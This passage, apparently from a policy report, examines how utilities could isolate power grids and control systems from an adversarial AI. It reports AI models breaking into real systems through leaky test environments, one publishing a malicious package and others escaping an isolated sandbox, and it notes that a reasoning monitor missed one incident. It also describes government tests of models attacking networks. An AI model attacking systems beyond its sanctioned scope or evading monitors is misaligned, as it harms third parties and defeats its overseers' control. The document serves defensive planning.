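The order also suits a threat that comes from outside and worsens over days or weeks, such as rising tension between states. An AI failure may not develop that way. If the suspected AI belongs to a vendor and has a direct link to the control system, the company should cut that link first, whichever stage it belongs to. If the suspected AI is an agent in the office network, stages 1 and 2 may achieve little, and the company should go directly to stage 3. The Directorate insists that a graduated plan end in the ability to isolate the vital systems completely, and a company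 with that ability can skip stages.

The last step is to write the plan and test it. The guide recommends testing all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss its dependence on another that is still connected. After the company disconnects the networks, staff have to keep checking that they stay separate. They inspect the routing tables, which list the paths available to each router, and have monitoring tools regularly try to reach one network from the other. If an attempt succeeds, someone has reconnected the networks, accidentally or deliberately. If the AI might also control the monitoring tools, staff should inspect the cables in person as well.

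### Denmark, May 2023

Danish energy companies made such a cut while under attack in May 2023. Attackers broke into 22 of them within days through flaws in the Zyxel firewalls meant to guard their network boundaries. The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* describes the attack, drawing on an investigation by SektorCERT, which handles cyber incidents in Denmark's critical sectors.

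According to Kasabji's *Deep Dive into the May 2023 Cyber Attack on Danish Energy Infrastructure*, the attackers targeted 16 companies on 11 May and compromised 11. Some companies did not know they owned the vulnerable firewalls, a gap that mapping connections is supposed to reveal.

A second wave began on 22 May, when a SektorCERT sensor showed a member company's firewall downloading new software over an insecure connection. The attackers used the firewall to help flood targets in the United States and Hong Kong with traffic before the company disconnected from the internet. All the organisations hit in this wave had to disconnect too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure*. SektorCERT thought the attackers might have known of flaws that Zyxel had not yet disclosed. If so, installing updates could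 not have protected the companies. Disconnecting still worked because it doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the attacker used.

The companies called this "island mode", but press accounts disagree about what they disconnected from. Infosecurity Magazine says they disconnected from the internet. Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks* defines the term as isolation from the national electricity distribution network, and The Record also reports that companies disconnected from the main electric grid.

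The phrase more plausibly refers to a network cut. The attackers came in through internet-facing firewalls, so disconnecting power lines would not have kept them out. A local energy company that left the national grid without enough generation of its own would also have blacked out its customers, yet The Record reports that ordinary Danes noticed nothing. Control engineers do use the phrase for networks, and in IEC 62443 island mode means blocking all communication across a control system's boundary.

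SektorCERT and the companies stopped the attackers before critical services were affected. The case is good evidence that energy companies can disconnect from the internet in an emergency and keep supplying customers, although The Record describes significant disruption to the companies' own operations. It is weaker evidence about containing an adversarial AI, because an outside organisation was watching the companies' traffic and the intruders were still at the edge of the network when the companies disconnected.

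### How well AI models cross network boundaries

The UK's AI Security Institute uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can plan and carry out long attacks without human help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two of these ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily each time it multiplied the computing power available during the attack, with no plateau. Defenders should therefore expect that a model which gets stuck halfway might get further with more computing power.

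In spring 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in tests by the AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 on the corporate range, The Last Ones. The institute pointed out that the improvement came from a later version of an existing model rather than a new release. If a utility assessed its defences against a model at launch, that assessment could be out of date within weeks.

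A success rate of three in ten may be enough for an AI that can try again unnoticed, but it is poor if one failure ends the attack, so much depends on whether anyone is watching. The institute acknowledges in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

The AI Security Institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy. Despite its name, the range simulates a research company's office network and contains no industrial controls. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network whose design had gone through threat modelling and a security review. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier corporate range, but it left none in this one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still got through in every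 completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429, and a fault in the test equipment cut short its twelfth. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. The network had automated security controls, but no staff monitored it or responded. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users or cloud systems. The models had no internet access, but a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials.

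The setup error makes the test less informative about outsiders breaking in but more realistic for an AI failure inside a utility, because an AI agent that a company has installed in its office network also starts on the inside and probably has credentials. The absence of defenders matters more, because alert staff might have noticed the intrusion and disconnected the network, and the test can't show how often they would have done so in time.

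The results count against relying on segmentation alone. Firewalls and access rules on a carefully designed network did not stop these models, and the attacks cost far less than the IEC 62443 scale implies for an attacker of that skill. At utilities with weaker segmentation, a comparable model with a foothold in the office network would have a good chance of getting further. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

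None of these ranges tested a network that staff had physically disconnected, so the results don't weaken the case for isolation points and may strengthen it. But companies have less time to use those points. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company that disables remote access on Monday and waits until Thursday to disconnect its office could give a similar model several chances to cross into the control network. If the company suspects an AI in its office network, it should be ready to make the stage 3 cut within an hour.

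## Air gaps and one-way data links

An air-gapped control network has no standing connection to cut, so nobody has to notice a problem in time to disconnect it. A company that instead plans to disconnect its network within an hour needs somebody to notice the problem within that hour. But an air gap also means losing everything the connection was useful for, so companies tend to reserve it for a few systems.

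### When to choose a permanent gap

Whether to isolate a system permanently or only when needed depends mainly on how much data it must exchange with outsiders and how bad an intrusion would be. A reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a reading goes out of range, needs no instructions from outside, and its failure could contribute to a serious accident. A permanent air gap therefore causes little disruption and helps protect against such an accident. A transmission control room needs readings from its neighbours and schedules from the regional system operator all day, so its owner would normally keep those links and prepare to cut them if necessary.

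A utility might leave its SCADA system connected but keep backup copies of its software on a machine with no network connection, so that an AI in the control network can't corrupt them.

Air gaps tend to fail gradually, as staff find ways of working across the gap or a contractor adds a connection for convenience.

Many companies want something in between, with readings going out and nothing coming in.

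### How a data diode works

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, a light source on the protected side shines down an optical fibre to a detector on the other side. The outer end has no light source and the inner end has no detector, so no software on the outside can send a signal back through the fibre. A firewall can also be set to pass data in only one direction, but that setting can be changed.

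This arrangement suits monitoring but rules out remote control. A power station's historian can send turbine temperatures through the diode every second, and engineers, the turbine's manufacturer or an AI forecasting model can read them on an office server. An engineer at home who sees that a bearing is overheating has to phone the station and ask someone to slow the turbine. The engineer also can't request last March's readings from the historian, because the diode blocks inbound requests.

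Diodes also break any transfer that relies on a reply. Under TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, two computers first exchange short messages called a handshake. The sender then waits for the receiver to acknowledge the data, and resends whatever went missing. A diode blocks the replies, so the sender gives up. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping handshakes.

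The usual solution is to put a helper computer on each side of the diode. The inner helper completes the handshake with the historian and acknowledges the data as though it were the final recipient. It then streams the data through the diode using a protocol that requires no reply, and the outer helper passes it on. The inner helper gets no confirmation that the data arrived. Designers therefore number the packets so that the outer helper can detect missing ones, and add extra copies or error-correcting data so that it can often recover them.

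According to the Australian Signals Directorate, data diodes can keep some data flowing during a long isolation. A transmission company that has cut its office off from its control network could still send meter readings out through a diode, so staff would have less to relay by phone or on paper.

A diode that only lets data out of the plant stops an AI in the office from commanding the plant, but an AI inside the plant can still send out false readings or stolen passwords. Reversing the diode would block these but let commands in, which is worse. If staff suspect that an AI is already inside, they should unplug the diode as well.

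### The layered design of nuclear plants

Nuclear plants show how one-way links can fit into a whole site's design. The United States has 55 operating nuclear plants with 94 reactors, and their critical digital systems are not connected to outside networks, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

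The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable design in its guide to cybersecurity programmes for power reactors. In the February 2022 draft of the current version, the NRC staff set out five nested security levels, which loosely follow the physical zones of a plant from the public area to the vital area around the reactor. The numbering reverses the Purdue model's, so Level 4 is the most protected. It holds the systems that perform safety and security functions, along with any supporting equipment whose failure would impair them.

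Data may flow only outward, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The staff prefer to enforce this with hardware that has a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other. Where a less secure system needs to start a connection to a critical one, they advise blocking everything by default and requiring a written justification and risk analysis for each exception.

An AI that has taken over a plant's office network may be able to read the reactor's coolant temperature, because that reading has passed outward through two diodes. It could not send a command to a safety system over the same route, because the hardware in both diodes prevents signals from travelling inward.

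The draft also suggests using analogue signals at strategic points. A voltage that represents a water level can't carry a program, though the reading may still be false.

The preference for hardware has been under discussion at the NRC. Gavrilas (2023), in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, told the commissioners that the staff had revised the guide partly because of a 2021 letter from the NRC's reactor safety advisers. The letter concerned one-way links "not implemented in software", both between safety systems and less important ones and between the plant and the internet.

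Only one of the 55 plants based its security plan on the NRC's guide. The other 54 used an NRC-accepted template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. Both documents contain 147 security controls. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports that NRC inspectors have found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, but it still judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust. The deficiencies cover every part of the plants' cybersecurity programmes, so the total doesn't show how often the isolation was at fault. From 2026 the NRC will inspect each plant every three years instead of every two, which cuts inspections from 27 a year to 19.

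The rules are also becoming more flexible. For reactors licensed under a newer set of rules, NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) treats data diodes as optional. It allows remote monitoring and even remote control, provided an attacker could not use the connection to bring about any step of an accident or break-in that the operator has analysed. A June 2026 draft, NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), would extend this approach to reactors licensed under the older rules. The same month, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive security rules, including some on cybersecurity, with performance-based ones.

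There is a reasonable case for this, because some new reactor designs may be unable to release dangerous amounts of radiation whatever their computers do, and a rigid rule would burden them for little gain. But the approach relies on analysts thinking of every route an attacker could take, and a capable AI might find one they missed. A diode blocks the return path even if nobody anticipated the attack. The newer rule also focuses on radiation doses outside the site and on physical security. An AI that shut down a dozen reactors at once might cause neither kind of harm but would leave the grid badly short of power.

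### What still crosses an air gap

The NRC staff do not consider a data diode adequate protection by itself. Attackers can get around it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless connections and people on site. The staff want plants to protect a computer with no data connections as diligently as a networked one.

The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, showed that malware can cross an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It could spread on USB memory sticks. Once it reached the right controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It did this without live instructions from its makers, who had built everything it needed into the program.

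An adversarial AI outside a plant could try the same thing by writing an ordinary program for that plant and getting it across the gap. The AI itself would probably not cross, since the most capable models need far more computing power than a control room has.

Software updates give such a program a regular opportunity to get in. If a protection system sits behind a diode that only lets data out, someone has to carry its updates in by hand. The NRC staff accept this if the plant checks that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. Both checks are worth doing, but a new program written by an AI will not be on any list of known malware. If the AI has already got into the vendor's systems, the update may be malicious before the vendor sends it, and the check for alteration will not detect that.

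Cutting a network off can increase this traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that isolated operators rely more on removable media, and that the machine they use to scan memory sticks may stop receiving updates. Security patches also arrive late, if at all.

A contractor who services controllers at several sites may plug their own laptop into all of them, and an infection picked up at the first site can reach the rest without using any network. The NRC staff therefore count maintenance laptops among the equipment that a plant has to control, even if they are only connected for an hour. A replacement sensor could also end an air gap unintentionally, because many off-the-shelf devices have built-in wireless.

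Forged work orders also cross an air gap as easily as genuine ones.

### Checking that the gap exists

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its supposedly sealed test environments had been open to the internet. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left a connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, the company that supplied the environments.

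The models used the connection to break into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out the system was real.

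By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It changed this explanation after further experiments, concluding that the models had reasoned with a bias towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still thinks that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all the incidents.

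Utilities need to check that their isolation works. Two companies that specialise in this kind of work wrongly believed that an air gap was in place, and about six months passed between the first incident and the discovery. Anthropic thinks it would have found the problem sooner if it had tested every path to the internet beforehand and monitored the logs in real time.

The NRC staff describe a thorough way to find connections that are missing from a plant's drawings. Engineers start at each critical device and follow every cable to its end. Where they can't follow a cable on foot, they can test it electronically.

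The check shouldn't depend on what an AI reports about its own surroundings. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal.

Checking would not have been enough in the case that prompted Anthropic's review. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that really was isolated. According to Anthropic, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An inspector looking for a wrong setting might have found nothing. This is a good argument for physical gaps around the most important systems, since an AI can't use a software flaw to reach a system that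 has no connection to its own.

### Whether physical limits can hold a superintelligence

All of these examples involve people or current AI models. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater ask whether any barrier could work against a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human. They hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible, because such a system would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

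In one illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. They add defenses as AIvan becomes more capable. They store their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and switch to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. As a last resort, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused.

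A one-time pad limits the information an AI can get from an intercepted message. Suppose a control room sends a command as a single digit. The sender adds a secret random digit and sends only the last digit of the sum, so a command of 4 with a key of 9 becomes 3. An AI that intercepts the 3 learns nothing about the command, however intelligent it is, because each of the ten possible commands would produce a 3 with some key, and all the keys are equally likely. A data diode relies on a physical limit in much the same way. The AI could still defeat the one-time pad by stealing the key or persuading someone to hand it over.

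Vermeer and Heitzenrater recognise that an AI could use people to get around any technical barrier. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by splitting a secret among them. If an AI had an independent one in five chance of fooling each of three people, it would fool all three less than 1% of the time. The chances would not be independent if all three people relied on the same forged message from head office.

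Each layer takes the AI time and effort to get through and raises the chance that somebody notices, which gives people time to respond. The layers cannot guarantee perfect containment.

Critics reply that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and anyone who can manipulate a person with access can get past shielding or encryption. Limiting how much data can pass may not help much, because a short message can do a lot of damage. The critics also doubt there is time to secure the world's infrastructure and repeatedly re-evaluate it, since that could take years and AI might improve much faster. They do not dismiss containment altogether, and they consider requiring several people to agree the most promising safeguard. If it worked, it would also protect against people who misuse AI.

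Neither side expects an AI to break the laws of physics or containment to be perfect. Stuxnet crossed an air gap by exploiting the ways people worked around it. The two sides disagree about how far defenders can reduce such workarounds, at how many sites, and how soon.

The dispute is also about detection, and on this point the misconfigured tests favour the critics. The Claude models made no attempt to hide their activity, yet the first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Those organisations lacked the layered defences that Vermeer and Heitzenrater have in mind, so the tests don't refute the hypothesis, but they suggest that few ordinary companies would get the warning it relies on.

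The RAND position seems right for a reactor's protection system, because the boundary is small, few people can cross it, and inspectors visit. The position is much harder to defend for an entire electricity sector, where a contractor may carry the same laptop into forty substations in a month.

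## Dividing a power grid into islands on purpose

Air gaps and data diodes keep an AI's commands out of a control room, but operators have to open the tie lines to block disturbances from a neighbouring grid. The separated part must then supply its own power, and whether it can keep running depends largely on where its planners drew the boundary.

### How fast frequency falls

Suppose a region has 8,000 megawatts of generation and 10,000 megawatts of demand, and imports the difference. When its tie lines open, the region is 2,000 megawatts short and frequency starts to fall. The initial rate of the fall, in hertz (cycles per second) per second, is

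f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

where f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall in megawatts and E is the kinetic energy of the region's spinning generators in megawatt-seconds. If the region runs at 50 hertz and has 40,000 megawatt-seconds stored, the rate is 50 × 2,000 / 80,000, or 1.25 hertz per second.

The 2 is there because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. In this region a 1% drop, or 0.5 hertz, releases about 800 megawatt-seconds. A shortfall of 2,000 megawatts uses that up in 0.4 seconds, which again gives a fall of 1.25 hertz per second.

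At that rate, frequency takes 0.8 seconds to fall to 49 hertz, the level at which automatic load shedding begins in continental Europe. Operators can't react that fast, and governors need several seconds to add much power. To stop the fall, relays have to disconnect about 2,000 megawatts of demand almost at once.

If the operators know the separation is coming, they can shed the 2,000 megawatts of load first, and frequency will barely move when the lines open. Stockton recommends that regions short of generation do this gradually just before they separate. Shedding load early also helps the neighbouring regions, which would otherwise have 2,000 megawatts too much generation when the lines opened, causing their frequency and voltage to rise.

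With half the stored energy, the same region would reach 49 hertz in 0.4 seconds. Many grids are losing this energy because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronic inverters and don't add inertia the way a spinning generator does. ENTSO-E (2023), the association of European transmission operators, calculated how fast frequency would initially change after many different two-way splits of continental Europe's grid. ENTSO-E (2024) used the term "global severe splits" for those that risk blacking out the entire continental grid. It proposed adding stored energy to make such splits rarer, without requiring the grid to survive all of them. ENTSO-E (2025) adds that the location of that energy matters too, because each part has only its own generators after a split.

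In *Planning-Stage Assessment of Battery-Supported Regional Islanding*, Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues (2026) simulated South Australia's grid with every link to its neighbours removed, for one day in each year from 2025 to 2050. In every simulated hour, the island had less stored energy than their chosen threshold of 10,000 megawatt-seconds. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the threshold is only illustrative and the count covers conventional generators but not any similar support from batteries.

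In the researchers' results for 2046, separation raised South Australia's worst shortfall from 1,366 to 1,531 megawatts, but the state was short of power for 15 hours either way. The batteries didn't close the gap, and they delivered a third less energy over the day than when the state was connected. The researchers tested a plan for a connected grid, which wasn't designed to make South Australia self-sufficient.

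### Automatic load shedding

Load-shedding relays act on the frequency they measure locally, so they still work if an AI has taken over the control room, unless the AI has also changed their settings.

The relays shed load in steps, because cutting too much is also dangerous. If they cut 3,000 megawatts in the example, generation would exceed demand by 1,000 megawatts and frequency would climb. SERC, the reliability body for much of the south-eastern United States, requires the steps to be 0.2 to 0.5 hertz apart, with none below 58.4 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. Each relay must wait at least six cycles, a tenth of a second, so that it doesn't respond to a momentary dip.

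SERC also requires planners to simulate shortfalls of 13%, 22% and 25%. The example region's shortfall, 20% of its demand, is within that range. A region that imports 40% of its power is well outside it and would have to shed a lot of load in advance or risk a blackout.

NERC's *PRC-006-5*, the continental standard on load shedding, already requires American planners to identify parts of the grid that might become islands, including any designed to detach, and to use these as a basis for the load-shedding programme. A utility planning a deliberate island can therefore start from existing studies, although they mainly cover how to survive the first minute.

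### Choosing the boundary

The easiest place to divide a grid is across lines that carry little power, because opening them changes little on either side. *Frequency Stability of the European Interconnected Power System Under Grid Splitting* (Mosca, Bompard and colleagues, 2020) ranks the worst places for Europe's grid to split, using the inertia and running generation on each side and the power flowing between them. Planners can use the same measures to find the best places.

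When a grid splits by accident, an island can have far more generation than demand. In a Florida disturbance described in an NRC document, relays left two generating units that had been producing about 532 megawatts in an area with 105 megawatts of demand. The staff disconnected the generators about six minutes later.

Each island must also control its own voltage. Motors and transformers draw reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work but affects voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so an island needs equipment that can supply or absorb it near its main cities. An island with plenty of generation could still fail if all of it is 500 kilometres from its largest city.

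The generators on each side must also be able to stay in step. When a long line joins two groups of generators, the power flowing between them is proportional to the sine of the angle by which one group's rotors lead the other's. If the leading group speeds up a little, the angle grows and the group sends more power down the line, which slows it again. Past 90 degrees, a larger angle means less power, and if the angle grows too far, nothing pulls the leading group back and the two groups lose step. NERC's *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), a guideline on operating limits, says that planners commonly set their simulations to disconnect a generator once its rotor is 120 degrees away from the others, and sometimes use 180 degrees instead.

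After a disturbance, generators with strong lines between them tend to swing together. Engineers call such generators coherent and try to keep them in the same island. A boundary through a coherent group would cut strong lines and could leave each island connected by weak ones.

In practice, islanding is limited by how many lines operators have to open and who runs the island afterwards. Some researchers have proposed separate power districts around American ports and bases, such as those at Norfolk, Virginia. Stockton objects that isolating Norfolk would mean opening too many breakers, that it probably lacks enough generation for even its most critical customers, and that nobody clearly has the authority to run it as a separate system.

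To contain an AI, the electrical boundary should also follow the boundary between control systems, so the boundary that works best electrically may be a poor choice. Suppose the AI in Northern's control room can command six substations that end up on Southern's side of the cut. Southern would be disconnected from Northern's generators, but the AI could still operate the switches in those substations.

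### Algorithms that draw the line during a disturbance

Power flows change by the hour, so a boundary that works on a mild night may work poorly on a hot afternoon. Engineers have therefore written algorithms that choose a boundary while a disturbance is developing. *Multi-Layer Spectral Clustering Approach to Intentional Islanding In Bulk Power Systems* (2019) describes this kind of islanding as a last resort.

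Most of the methods begin by identifying which generators are swinging together. *Online Coherence Identification Using Dynamic Time Warping for Controlled Islanding* (2017) uses live voltage and current readings from phasor measurement units, sensors that time-stamp many readings a second. Its algorithm estimates each generator's rotor angle, compares how the angles move, and groups the generators accordingly. In the paper's test case, a series of outages made the system unstable after about 11 seconds, so the algorithm had to finish before then.

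The next step is to choose which lines to cut between the groups. *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (2020) treats this as a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the lines that separate the groups while interrupting the least power. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018) notes that researchers have used two measures for this step. One is the sum of the flows on the lines to be cut, and the other is the sum of the mismatches between generation and demand in each island.

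A boundary that leaves little mismatch between generation and load can still interrupt a large flow of power. If it crosses two lines, one carrying 500 megawatts into the island and the other carrying 500 out, the mismatch is roughly zero and the island needs to shed hardly any load. But the cut interrupts 1,000 megawatts of flow. That power has to take new routes on both sides at once, which may overload other lines.

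*A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees* (2023) requires that, after any load shedding, generation match load in each island and no remaining line exceed its capacity. Each island must also contain at least one generator capable of a black start, in case the island fails.

Choosing the boundary in real time is attractive during storms and equipment failures but risky against an adversarial AI. The algorithm depends on measurements from across the grid, and an AI that could falsify some of them could influence where the grid divides. Operators would also learn only after the split which substations they had to run. It seems safer to run such algorithms in advance, under many conditions, and choose a fixed boundary that works acceptably in most of them.

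### Out-of-step relays and Florida's automatic separation

When two parts of a grid fall out of step, relays have to separate them within seconds, but the ordinary relays on transmission lines are poorly suited to determining where to split the grid. Many are distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is by dividing the line's voltage by its current. A nearby fault lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops. A large power swing has the same effect and can make a distance relay disconnect a healthy line.

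An out-of-step relay also tracks how quickly the ratio changes, because the ratio jumps almost instantly in a fault but moves more gradually in a swing. A common design measures how long the ratio takes to move between two thresholds. If the change is slow, the relay can block nearby distance relays from acting. It opens its own line only if the two sides have lost step and engineers have chosen that line as a place to separate.

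Florida uses such relays in a permanent separation scheme. The peninsula connects to the rest of the Eastern Interconnection only in the north, so it has a natural boundary. Studies showed that if Florida lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation at one site while importing heavily, its generators could lose step with the rest of the interconnection. In that case, the scheme automatically separates the peninsula at places chosen in advance. NERC presents Florida Power & Light's simulations of the scheme working and failing.

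| | The scheme works | The scheme fails |
|---|---|---|
| What opens the lines | The scheme itself and four out-of-step relays | Two out-of-step relays, then distance relays on eight other lines |
| Where the grid divides | At tie lines between operators' areas | Inside the neighbouring areas, so Florida's island includes some of their generation and demand |
| Time until separation | About 2.7 seconds | About 3.7 seconds |
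| Effect on voltage | Less severe | Voltage at some Florida power plants briefly falls to about 40% of normal |

The extra second matters because low voltage can make power plants disconnect. In the failed case, voltage at a nuclear plant outside Florida stays below 90% of normal for almost two seconds. The operators would also be left with an unplanned island that includes parts of other companies' networks.

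Even when the separation succeeds, Florida loses more than 2,500 megawatts of generation and 3,200 megawatts of imports, and the relays disconnect about 5,000 megawatts of customer load in steps at 59.6, 59.4 and 59.2 hertz. Other relays automatically reconnect the tie lines once voltage and frequency are acceptable, probably within seconds of the separation.

Automatic reclosing suits the loss of a power station, since Florida then needs its neighbours' help as soon as possible. It would be a serious mistake if the purpose were to isolate Florida from an AI on the other side. Operators who wanted to use Florida's boundary to contain an AI would first have to disable the reclosing.

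### Telling a recoverable swing from a cascade

In February 2008 a fault in south Florida lasted longer than it should have and set off large swings in frequency and voltage. According to the FRCC (2008), the state's reliability council at the time, the first swings died down within 10 seconds and the peninsula stayed connected to neighbouring grids. Only the first of nine load-shedding steps operated. If relays had separated Florida during those 10 seconds, the state would have needlessly lost its neighbours' support.

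But a relay can't wait 10 seconds to see whether a swing dies down, because in the Florida simulations the grid breaks up in less than four. It has to distinguish a recoverable swing from the start of a cascade early, when the two can look much the same from one point on the grid.

The outcome may also depend on events the relay can't measure. For example, a swing might be about to fade when an overloaded line 300 kilometres away sags into a tree and disconnects. The voltage and current at the border would not have shown this in time.

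Making the relays less sensitive carries its own risk. The IEEE PSRC, the relay committee of an international engineering association, says it is never desirable to trip on a stable swing. But Steve Naumann, a former transmission executive whom Stockton consulted, warns that frequency might not fall far enough to trigger a separation relay before a cascade begins. Neighbouring operators also disagree on a threshold. NERC has found that the regional coordinators who oversee grid reliability vary widely in how they judge whether a cascade will stop by itself.

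Florida's scheme avoids much of this difficulty because engineers designed it for a few events they had studied in detail, at a boundary largely set by geography. An adversarial AI would not keep to those events. It could cause swings just below the threshold, or change the settings so that relays opened needlessly or failed to open. For this reason, Stockton considers it very risky to rely on automatic separation, and would have the government order the separation on warning of an attack, with the automatic scheme as a fallback.

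### Stockton's multistate islands

Stockton's plan, published in July 2026, starts from the 64 balancing authorities in the United States, each of which matches generation to demand in its own area. A few tie lines connect each area to its neighbours, and the authority's staff already know the equipment and can order load shedding. Creating an island with the same boundary would therefore mean opening only a few lines, and one organisation would be in charge from the start.

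The areas vary widely in size. The Gainesville, Florida, area serves less than 2% of the demand of its neighbour Florida Power & Light, and would make a fragile island. Stockton would merge the ten areas of peninsular Florida into one island, and do the same in the Carolinas, the Pacific Northwest and the Southwest. The draft map has 13 islands in the 48 contiguous states, with part of the Mountain West still undecided. The islands would exist only in an emergency. A former manager of a small balancing authority told Stockton there was no chance that such organisations would change their boundaries outside one.

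A cascade could start inside a very large island, such as the area served by PJM, which has 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Stockton suggests preparing to subdivide such areas, which would also let each part rely on nearby sources of reactive power. Some divisions would not work, though. The District of Columbia uses about 83 times as much energy as it produces, so it has to stay connected to power stations in Pennsylvania.

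The main alternative to multistate islands is the microgrid, a small network that can disconnect and run on its own generators. The United States has about 700 microgrids and more than 148,000 public water systems. Microgrids cost an average of $2.1 million to $4 million per megawatt, depending on the type, so building them for even a small share of those water systems would be extremely expensive. Multistate islands would use existing power stations, and each would be large enough to include the waterworks and telephone networks its hospitals need.

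They would still need studies, training and exercises, which Stockton wants Congress to fund. Some would also be short of fuel or electricity. New England, for example, gets half its power from gas but has few pipelines, and California could not serve all its customers without imports.

### The case for keeping the grid whole

Transmission operators who spoke to Stockton anonymously disliked the idea of islanding a grid on purpose. One said that "you always want as many interconnected systems as possible for resilience", and that islanding goes totally against this. In their experience, importing power is one of their most useful tools when a storm or a fault takes out generation.

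A region that separates its grid on purpose cuts itself off from outside power, and recent events show how much a region can depend on that power. On 6 September 2022, a heat wave pushed California's demand to a record 52,061 megawatts, and about 8,000 megawatts from neighbouring areas helped prevent blackouts, according to the news site ArcaMax. In August 2021, Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines feeding New Orleans, and the whole city lost its normal supply, according to Fortune (2026).

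Separating can also fail to protect either side. During the north-eastern blackout of November 1965, operators on Long Island cut their link to Consolidated Edison in New York City to protect their own system. Their system failed anyway, and Consolidated Edison lost the power that Long Island had been sending. The federal regulator at the time concluded that operators should not separate too quickly, and that neighbours should agree in advance on when to stop helping each other. But Consolidated Edison chose to stay connected to the rest of New York State, and Stockton thinks it might have survived if it had separated.

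Stockton accepts most of the operators' argument and wants islanding only when a cascade or an attack is imminent or under way. They disagree about whether that exception is worth preparing for. The operators' experience comes from storms and equipment failures, when neighbouring grids try to help. That experience is a weaker guide when an AI controls a neighbour's generators, because the tie lines may then do more harm than good.

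For a failure in one area, operators also have the less drastic option of cutting off the unstable part of the grid and leaving everything else connected. Stockton thinks they should keep this option among their emergency plans. If an AI controlled only Northern's control room, Southern and a dozen other utilities could all disconnect their lines to Northern and go on sharing power among themselves. They would keep most of the benefits that the operators want to protect. Northern's customers would bear most of the harm, since they would be on an isolated grid with the AI.

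Islanding works only if the AI is confined to one area. Stockton acknowledges that it can't stop malware from moving between utilities, and many utilities buy the same equipment. In an industry survey Stockton cites, more than 85% of utilities relied on inverters, all remotely accessible, from companies with ties to the Chinese government and military. Stockton warns that an attack on weaknesses shared by every island could do as much damage as a cascading failure, even if no failure spread from one island to another.

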